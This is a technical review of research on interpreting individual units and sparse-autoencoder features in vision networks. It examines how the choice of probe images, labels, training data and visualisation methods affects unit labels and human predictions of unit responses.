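The units for buses show how much the choice of test images can matter. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses, to test units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". The table compares the results on the two image collections.

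| Network | Units labelled "bus" | Highest IoU on Broden | Most buses among a unit's top 100 ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places | 17 | 0.17 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0.11 | 58 |
| VGG-16, trained on Places | 7 | 0.15 | 53 |

Of the two GoogLeNet networks, the one trained on Places has the best bus unit when tested on Broden, but the one trained on ImageNet has the best when tested on ImageNet. The ImageNet network also has more bus units, though all 25 count as only one unique detector. This is just one concept, and the ImageNet network was probably trained on the same photographs used in the ImageNet test. Even so, the number of unique detectors alone does not show which network represents a given object better.

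### The influence of labels and tasks

ImageNet and Places differ in their labels as well as their photographs, so experiments without labels help show which difference matters. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNets trained on tasks such as solving image puzzles, ordering the frames of a video or predicting sounds, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. It never received colour as input, so this is a simple case of the training images limiting the types of unit a network learns.

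Object units can still develop without labels if the task requires objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a generator trained on unlabelled photographs to produce realistic pictures of kitchens. One of its layers had 19 units that matched objects such as ovens and chairs, and 41 that matched parts of objects. A generator has to draw objects to produce a convincing kitchen, whereas a network that restores colours can often rely on texture. Scene labels may still encourage object units to develop.

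More recently, Dravid and colleagues compared vision models trained on different image collections and for different tasks, including generating images and matching images with text. The models still had units with closely matching activations, while untrained networks had hardly any. Some of what units learn therefore does not depend on one particular collection. But the researchers looked for matches using images generated from ImageNet's class names, so they could easily have missed shared units for other content. Because the models also differ in architecture and task, the study cannot show how much changing only the collection would matter.

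A more direct test would train two networks on the same photographs, labelled by scene for one and by main object for the other. Any difference between the two networks' units would then come from the labels.

### Retraining on the other collection

Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a procedure known as fine-tuning. They compared the label of each unit in the last convolutional layer before and after retraining. In the first network, 54.4% of the units kept the same label, compared with 52.7% in the second.

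Units that changed what they detected often switched to something that looked similar. Of the 117 units that changed between ImageNet and Places, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other eight showed no clear similarity. One unit that had detected white dogs later detected waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures.

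The number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising in the network that switched to training on Places, while it slowly fell in the network that switched to ImageNet. Because each network is compared with its own earlier state, these changes are good evidence that the new collection affects the units. But the photographs and labels changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

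The share of units that kept their concept is harder to interpret, because labels can also change during ordinary training. In an AlexNet trained only on Places, two units first detected roads, but one later detected cars and the other aeroplanes. Continuing to train a network on its original collection would show how many labels change without new images. Fine-tuning also starts from existing units, so the high share of unchanged units doesn't mean that two separately trained networks would have half their units in common.

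### Single units and random directions

All these comparisons assume that a single unit is meaningful to examine. The MNIST experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* cast doubt on this, because the top images for random combinations of units had as much in common as those for single units. The same paper also tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using photographs that the network had not seen during training. The top photographs for random combinations again seemed to share clear themes, which suggests that the MNIST result was not simply due to digits being so alike.

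Bau and colleagues examined the same question with Network Dissection. Replacing the units with random combinations of units should hardly change the number of unique detectors if meaningful directions are common, but should reduce it if training makes single units special.

They took the 256 activations f(x) in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places and multiplied them by a random rotation Q:

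$$r = Q f(x), \qquad f(x) = Q^{\mathsf T} r$$

Each of the 256 new values is a random combination of all the old ones. The second equation recovers the original activations, so no information is lost. If g is the rest of the network, the function

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf T} r)$$

gives exactly the same answers as before. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

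The extended study also tested whether a network could learn from the rotated activations. The original network recognised 50.3% of scenes. After the researchers retrained the later layers from scratch, accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The rotation removed most of the units that matched a concept without making the activations less useful for recognising scenes.

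The two experiments reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured different things. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* relied on inspecting a few images with the strongest responses, while Network Dissection also counts weaker responses across a whole collection. Suppose unit A responds only to lamps, with activations up to 8, and unit B only to beds, with activations up to 10. The combination (A + B)/√2 reaches 7.1 for the best beds and 5.7 for the best lamps, so its top nine images may show only beds.

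The mixture would show up as a lower IoU. Suppose beds cover 1,000 pixels in the collection, and the activation threshold selects 800 pixels for each unit or combination. If all 800 pixels for unit B are on beds, its IoU for beds is 800/1,000 = 0.8. If the combination has 500 pixels on beds and 300 on lamps, its IoU for beds is 500/1,300 ≈ 0.38.

Zhou and colleagues found an example of this. The top image patches for a combination of units that matched heads looked highly consistent, but the combination's IoU was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on an AlexNet trained on Places and one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost many unique detectors. The Places network lost more, which they attribute to it having more detectors at the start.

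The ImageNet result came from the same architecture and training collection that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* had used, so a difference between digits and photographs cannot explain the whole disagreement. However, the two experiments may have examined different layers. Network Dissection needs a convolutional layer, while *Intriguing properties of neural networks* discusses the last layer before the output, which in AlexNet is fully connected.

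The rotation experiment shows that fewer random directions than single units match Broden's concepts, but not that random directions are meaningless. It also leaves the question open for MNIST, because Broden has no labels for pen strokes. Researchers could label loops and strokes in the digits and calculate the IoU for single units and random directions.

### Are these units object detectors?

Gale and colleagues object to the term "object detector" because a unit can miss most examples of an object even when the images that activate it most consistently show that object. They tested AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. For one unit in the first fully connected layer, 59 of the top 60 photographs (98%) showed monarch butterflies, above the 75% required in the 2014 study. But the tested photographs included 1,241 of monarchs, and 72 of those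 did not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold finds more butterflies but also produces more false alarms. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Recall is the share of butterflies above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. The butterfly unit reached an informedness of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. Yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above this threshold were not of butterflies. For every hidden unit they tested, at least 96% of the images above its best threshold were false alarms.

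These figures depend heavily on how rare the object is. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs, so if 10% of the other photographs exceed the threshold, they outnumber all the monarchs by 58 to 1. Across the three networks, buses made up no more than 58 of any bus unit's top 100 photographs, well below the 2014 standard. But buses were also rare, at only 0.3% of the test photographs, so a random selection of 100 would usually contain none.

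Gale and colleagues also showed people images synthesised for AlexNet units with a generator as the image prior. Each panel showed 100 images for one unit, and people decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer. When viewers recognised something in the images for a hidden unit, it usually did not match the class of the photograph that activated the unit most.

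This is a much lower share of interpretable units than the 2014 workers found, but those workers could name a colour or texture, while Gale and colleagues told people to answer no in such cases. The 2014 study also used parts of real photographs, and Gale and colleagues used synthesised images.

#### Evidence from removing units

Even a unit that is a poor detector on its own may help the network recognise a class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by removing single units. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

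In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background mainly affected the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. None of these classes appears in the unit's label, but all three objects often have writing on them. Like the dumbbell's arms, this writing can help a network recognise an object without being part of what people mean by the object's name.

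Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units tends to harm performance on the matching classes most. They think this shows that a unit responds to unknown features that are more common in a class, not that it detects the class. They consider the exact standard for a detector a matter of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard is that a unit should respond strongly to most examples of the object, and that most of its strong responses should be to that object.

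Bau, Zhu and colleagues do not respond directly to Gale and colleagues, but they provide further evidence that the network uses these units. They examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. The four most important units for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how accurately the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes; guessing would give 50%.

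| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units for a scene class reduced accuracy for that class to 53.0%, on average across all 365 classes. The researchers chose the units using training photographs and measured accuracy on separate ones, so the results do not simply reflect a lucky choice of units. Units that were important for many classes tended to match visual concepts better, judging by image regions that a separate computer vision model had labelled.

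One unit in the same network responded to aeroplanes, although Places has no class for them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, where it distinguished the two aeroplane classes from all others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so one can calculate it from informedness:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{informedness} + 1}{2}$$

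The butterfly unit's informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%. By this measure, the unit that Gale and colleagues reject as a butterfly detector does better than the aeroplane detector, although the two were tested on different sets of photographs. The aeroplane unit would produce many false alarms. If its recall and specificity were both 85.6%, then among 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 200 of them showing aeroplanes, it would pick out 171 of the aeroplanes and about 14,400 other images.

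## The same trained network examined with different sets of images

The label given to a unit can change with the images used to examine it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the units of one trained network using two collections of photographs. About half of the units that matched a concept in both collections received very different labels. Newer methods rely less on a fixed set of images, but the choice of images still affects their results.

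### One scene network, two probe sets

The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365. One probe set was ADE20k, with 19,733 photographs of scenes, and the other was Pascal, with 10,103 photographs from an object-recognition contest. Both are part of Broden. The researchers applied Network Dissection to the last hidden layer. This method measures the overlap (IoU) between a unit's strongest responses and the regions people labelled. Of the layer's 512 units, 123 reached the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both sets. The table shows six of them.

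| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU in ADE20k | IoU in Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 318 | Computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | Washer | Bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The main text of the study gives 60 units with very different labels, while the supplement gives 69, or 56% of the 123 units. The higher figure is better supported because the supplement lists all 69 units with their scores. The count also depends on judgement. The list includes two units that changed from "car" to "bus", which many people would call similar, but leaves out unit 318, which changed from "computer" to "TV".

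The probe set also affected explanations of the network's answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted each answer from the objects people had labelled in the photograph. With ADE20k as the probe set, the objects with the largest weights for hockey arenas included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road.

#### Concept vectors

A concept may involve many units at once. To find such a concept, researchers can train a linear classifier on all the activations in a layer to distinguish images that contain the concept from images that don't. The classifier's weights form a concept vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal for each of 32 concepts, then compared their directions:

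$$\cos(v_A, v_P) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_P}{|v_A|\,|v_P|}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged only 0.09, ranging from slightly negative for rocks to 0.27 for ceilings. Random directions in a layer of 512 units have an average similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the two vectors for a concept were on average only a little more alike than random directions.

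Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well within their own collections. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they averaged 92.0 for ADE20k and 88.1 for Pascal. Low similarity therefore does not prove that the vectors represent different things. For example, if two units always have the same activation, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical answers despite a similarity of 0. Training two vectors on separate halves of ADE20k would show how much of the difference arises without changing the collection.

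### How concept frequency changes a label

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused these results. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

A unit's label can change solely because of how often different objects appear in the images. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to pool tables, slightly less to horses and much less to everything else. If two image collections each have 1,000,000 pixels, Network Dissection keeps the unit's 5,000 strongest responses in each.

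| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels showing pool tables | 1,000 | 0 |
| Pixels showing horses | 150 | 20,000 |
| Strongest responses on pool tables | 1,000 | 0 |
| Strongest responses on horses | 150 | 5,000 |
| IoU for "pool table" | 1,000/5,000 = 0.20 | 0 |
| IoU for "horse" | 150/5,000 = 0.03 | 5,000/20,000 = 0.25 |

The unit is labelled a pool table detector when tested with collection A and a horse detector when tested with collection B. It responds more strongly to pool tables, so the higher score for "horse" does not make that the better label.

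The cut-off excludes very rare concepts as well as those that cover much of the images. When 0.5% of responses are selected, a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit responds to all of it.

The same label can also cover different kinds of photograph. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A unit that responds to beds in ADE20k may therefore respond to sleeping cats in Pascal.

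#### Units with several meanings

A label could also change because a unit detects two unrelated things and each collection reveals only one. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 units for both of its labels on both collections. Only seven units scored above 0.04 for both labels on the same collection. One of them matched beds and curtains about equally well in ADE20k. The researchers conclude that units that detect several things do not explain the result.

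However, this check can miss units with two meanings. The example unit responds to both pool tables and horses, but it would fail the check because horses are too rare in collection A and pool tables are absent from collection B. The same could be true of unit 239, whose IoU was 0.011 for "horse" in ADE20k and zero for "pool table" in Pascal. The true number of units with two meanings could therefore be higher than the seven for which the check found direct evidence.

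A unit could also detect one general property, such as a large smooth surface, that has no label in either collection. Its label in each collection would then be whichever common object has that property. The overlap scores cannot distinguish this case from a unit with two separate meanings.

### The same effect in a language model

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the sentences that most activated single units of BERT, a language model. For one unit, the top questions from Quora suggested song titles, the top Wikipedia sentences suggested historical events, and the top sentences from novels mostly described people taking out objects. Across four collections, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. In their terms, a global concept becomes more common as activation rises, whatever kind of sentence is used, while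 a dataset-level concept does so only within one collection. Researchers cannot tell which type a unit represents from the top examples in a single collection.

### Automatic descriptions and their probe sets

Network Dissection needs images in which people have marked the concepts, which limits the choice of probe set. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains that CLIP-Dissect instead takes any unlabelled images and a list of words, uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image, and chooses the word that best matches the unit's strongest responses. Researchers can therefore use photographs similar to the training set, but the label still depends on which photographs and words they choose.

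INVERT uses labelled images to find the concept, or logical combination of concepts, that best separates a unit's high activations from its low ones. It measures the separation by the AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested many such scores and found that some failed mainly because they handled rare concepts poorly. The AUC, for example, favours concepts that are too general.

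Simple accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the 100 images that show dalmatians in a set of 100,000. The label "dalmatian" is 100% accurate. The label "dog", which fits 1,000 images, is wrong for 900 of them but still 99.1% accurate. The IoU separates the labels much better, with 1 for "dalmatian" and 0.1 for "dog".

#### Describing the whole range of activations

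Most of these methods focus on a unit's strongest responses. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the best combination of three concepts for each range, such as "street or car but not sky".

They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts at some level of activation. Mu and Andreas, who considered only the strongest responses, had found this for 31% of units. These judgements are subjective, but they suggest why labels change so easily. If a probe set lacks the object that activates a unit most, the unit's strongest responses to that set would be moderate in a set that includes the object, and they may be to an unrelated concept.

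The weakest responses mostly received combinations of colours as labels. Untrained networks received the same kinds of label, so these labels reveal little about what a unit has learned. La Rosa and colleagues obtained similar general findings with other concept collections, but acknowledge that the specific labels depend on the collection.

#### Generating the test images

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model and an image generator to search for a description of a unit. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it first averages the unit's activations over 50 photographs, then keeps the five classes with the highest averages and five random ones. The language model is given the names and scores of these classes and proposes a new concept. The generator produces five images of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score.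 After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label.

For one unit, the candidate labels from the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but the search produced "weightlifting", which scored higher. A method restricted to ImageNet's class names could not have produced this label. On average, the language model supplied the highest-scoring label for 25% of units, and the rest were given a name from the starting list.

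Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, which captions the image regions that most activate a unit and then summarises the captions. For each label, they generated new images and calculated the probability that one activated the unit more than a random photograph did. LINE averaged 0.95, and the other methods averaged 0.76 to 0.84. The test somewhat favours LINE because it used the same image generator as LINE. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but remained above those of the other methods.

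A second test, which used only real photographs, measured the correlation between a unit's activations and how well each photograph fitted the label. Correlations were low for every method, but LINE had the highest average, at 0.047, followed by Describe-and-Dissect at 0.041. On the two networks trained on Places, though, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher (0.064 and 0.057) than LINE (0.051 and 0.036). LINE's ImageNet starting list could be one reason. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame the list for a similar failure, in which the search missed a unit's response to graduation clothes.

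If the generator renders a concept badly, LINE may reject a correct description. The researchers expect this problem in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging. The generator's training images therefore take over part of the probe set's role.

*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) generates images for one unit and one class at a time. It searches for an image that raises both the unit's activation and the network's score for the class, and uses CLIP to check that the image fits the class name. For one unit of a ResNet-18, this revealed a response to spiders that was not apparent from the ImageNet photographs that activated it most. The evidence for this response is how strongly the spider in the generated image activates the unit, not the spider's presence, because the search is designed to draw one.

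The table summarises which images each method uses to find a description.

| Method | Images | Possible descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Fixed set with labelled regions | Labels in the set |
| Clustered explanations | Fixed set with labelled regions | Combinations of three labels |
| INVERT | Fixed set with labels | Labels or combinations of them |
| CLIP-Dissect | Fixed set without labels | Words from a given list |
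| Describe-and-Dissect | Regions from a fixed set, then generated images | Any text |
| LINE | ImageNet at the start, then generated images | Any text |

Fixed sets of images are still common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet photographs to label units and a separate collection of skin images for a medical application.

### Sparse autoencoders

In its basic version, a sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations x into rarely active features z and back again:

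$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Vz + c$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The autoencoder's method is similar to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of natural images, but it uses activations instead of pixels. The images whose activations it learns to reconstruct are a third collection, in addition to the network's training set and the probe set. The choice of these images can affect the features the autoencoder finds, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

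An autoencoder is less likely to learn a feature for content that is rare in the images used to train it. Suppose it has room for one more feature. A spider feature would reduce the total error by 50 (5 in each of 10 images), while a wood grain feature would reduce it by 1,000 (1 in each of 1,000 images), so training favours wood grain. With a collection containing many images of spiders, the same network could yield a spider feature instead.

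#### Features on unfamiliar images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ImageNet activations from three networks. They then used ImageNet to train linear classifiers on either the original activations or the autoencoders' features, and tested the classifiers on other images of the same classes. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the accuracy was with the autoencoders' features than with the original activations.

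| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Difficult photographs | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that the features improve generalisation to unfamiliar images, but the results only partly support this. ResNet lost accuracy in every test. All three networks lost accuracy on artistic images, possibly because features learned from photographs omit information needed to recognise a cartoon or a sculpture. However, DINOv2 became much more accurate on difficult photographs.

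*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its autoencoders, trained on ImageNet, reconstructed activations for photographs of faces and close-ups of textures with consistent accuracy. Many features active on these images also had matching top images in ImageNet. But good reconstruction does not show that each feature keeps the same meaning, because a combination of features can reproduce activations that no single feature describes well.

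*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found a persistent gap between familiar and unfamiliar data for sparse autoencoders. The gap did not appear with methods that calculated the features separately for each input instead of using a learned formula such as the one for z. The learned formula, and not only the features, may therefore be part of the problem.

The network's own training images also matter. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) used autoencoders to study CLIP models trained on a large collection of captioned images. It also tried this with models trained mainly on captioned ImageNet photographs, but the features it found were hard to interpret. This fits the diversity hypothesis, although the collections differ in other ways besides variety.

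Labels for features can fail in the same way as labels for units. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested language model features on the same content in English and Serbian. Features whose labels described a meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were the same.

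#### Differences that arise without new images

Two autoencoders can differ even if they learn from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights. Different runs of one large autoencoder on a language model shared only 30% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on different photographs shared 25% of their features, the change of photographs might explain very little of the difference.

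*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders need relatively little activation data to reconstruct activations well, but much more to learn reproducible features.

It is also hard to judge which features are more interpretable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with ones that had random weights. Trained features were sometimes clearer, but in two of the four layers many remained ambiguous. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that common measures of interpretability for image features did not correlate with one another or with a new score that the researchers had checked against human judgements. A claim that one image collection gives more interpretable features than another could therefore depend on the chosen measure.

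Many experiments use the same image collection throughout, so they cannot show whether their results depend on it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, trained its image autoencoders on ImageNet and evaluated them on ImageNet's validation photographs. A direct test would be to keep the network fixed and train several autoencoders on each of two collections. If the features depend on the collection, they should differ more between collections than between runs on the same collection.

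### Matching the training images or using several collections

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training images, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several different collections.

A matched probe set shows how a unit responds to the kind of image it was trained on. On unfamiliar images, the unit may respond to patterns that training never affected. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to striped gratings, follows this reasoning by training its autoencoders on natural photographs instead of the gratings. It also rotates the photographs at random, because natural scenes do not contain all orientations equally often. A probe set can therefore match the training images in content while correcting a bias that would distort the result.

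Finding a probe set that matches the training images is often difficult. Few collections have detailed concept labels, and the training images of some networks, such as DINOv3, are not public. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a way to measure the match. They kept the hidden layers of their Places network and retrained only its last layer to reproduce the original answers on each probe set. The retrained network gave the same answer as the original for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. ADE20k seems to be the closer match, although it also provided almost twice as many images for retraining.

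A disadvantage of a closely matched probe set is that it repeats the coincidences of the training images. If every dumbbell in both sets has an arm attached, the probe set cannot show whether a unit responds to the dumbbell or the arm, but photographs of dumbbells on the floor could. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examined a network trained on video recorded from infants' point of view, using a probe set that included single objects on white backgrounds. These images also separate an object from its usual surroundings, but they look unlike anything in the video.

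Comparing how strongly two collections activate a unit can help explain why they give it different labels. In BERT, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the other cases, all ten top sentences from one collection activated the unit more than any sentence from the other. Network Dissection sets a new threshold for every probe set, so even a collection that barely activates a unit can provide a label. Researchers could instead set the threshold on images similar to the training set and keep it for every other collection. A collection with no activation above the threshold would then give no label.

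Researchers can therefore combine the two recommendations by using a matched set to propose a label and other collections to test it. For unit 239, they could collect photographs of pool tables and horses from several sources and compare the unit's activations to see whether it responds to one, both or something the two have in common.

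## Tests of whether visualisations predict a unit's responses

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict how strongly the unit will respond to a new image. Researchers have tested this since 2020 on networks trained on photographs. Synthesised images helped people predict a unit's responses, but never clearly more than real photographs did. Both became much less useful when the test photographs produced less extreme responses.

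### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit of GoogLeNet and nine that activate it weakly. The participants then saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

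The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with Olah's method. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. In the second, 23 people, 13 of them unfamiliar with these networks, judged 80 units and sometimes saw fewer reference images.

| Reference images | Accuracy with synthesised images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
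| 9 strong and 9 weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| 9 strong and 9 weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| 1 strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants did little better than guessing, so both kinds of image clearly helped. Participants were more accurate with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than other participants. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

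Photographs may have an advantage because the test images are also photographs, and people may find two photographs easier to compare. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. That justifies the choice of test images but does not rule out the advantage. The result therefore does not show that synthesised images misrepresent what activates a unit.

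### Covering part of a photograph

In the earlier example of a bird on a branch, people could pass this test without knowing which of the two activates the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90×90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

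The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 18 pairs.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or mixed with synthesised images | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

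Simple rules did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. Both rules work without any information about the unit, probably because ImageNet photographs tend to show one clear subject against a plainer background. This may also explain how people reached 60% without reference images.

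*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeated the task with other networks and other visualisation methods, including MACO. 174 people judged output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and both the method and the network affected how often they chose correctly. The result for Olah's method on GoogLeNet may therefore not hold for every method, although output units are easier to check than hidden ones because each has a known class.

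### Larger networks and training sets

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer networks have more interpretable units, using the task with two photographs on nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthesised images helped less on every network where they were tested. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, but the larger ones were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest.

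Larger training sets did not help on average either. The comparison included two architectures, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained either on about a million ImageNet photographs or on 400 million captioned images. This result seems to contradict the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study, but the networks trained on captioned images also had a different task. An average over layers can also hide opposite changes in early and later layers. In both networks trained on captioned images, later layers were more interpretable than early ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets may help later layers at the expense of early ones. This would fit the experiments with fractals and single photographs, in which the training images mattered most in later layers.

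The average could also hide improvement in a minority of units, such as the shared units that Dravid and colleagues found to be more selective in larger models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that the 2023 experiment tested only about 80 of the thousands of units in each network.

#### Less extreme photographs

The earlier tests used photographs that activated each unit most or least strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with photographs at the 99th percentile of each unit's activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs and was close to chance when they were synthesised.

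In a collection of a million photographs, 10,000 activate a unit at least as strongly as one at the 99th percentile. People evidently learn little about the rest from nine reference images taken from the very top. The researchers consider the harder test fair because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones. But a unit with a smooth curve can still have several facets, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that most units respond to unrelated concepts at different levels of activation, which suggests that this is common.

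### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit with people would be very expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the Machine Interpretability Score. A program called DreamSim, which imitates human judgements of how similar two images are, takes the participant's place. For a test image q, the method calculates

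$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

where s is the average similarity of q to a set of reference images. The set E⁺ contains the images that activate the unit strongly, and E⁻ those that activate it weakly. If q⁺ is the test image with the higher activation and q⁻ the other, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

A larger constant α moves the program's probabilities further from 0.5. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.4. The two differences are 0.3 and −0.05, so with α = 6 the probability is sigmoid(2.1) ≈ 0.89. A unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

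The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy for individual units. Random variation in the human answers limits the possible correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to predict the easiest and hardest untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. A group of 236 new participants found the first set easier than random units and the second set harder.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same relationship appeared during training. The networks differed in architecture as well as training images, so these results do not show what causes the decline in interpretability.

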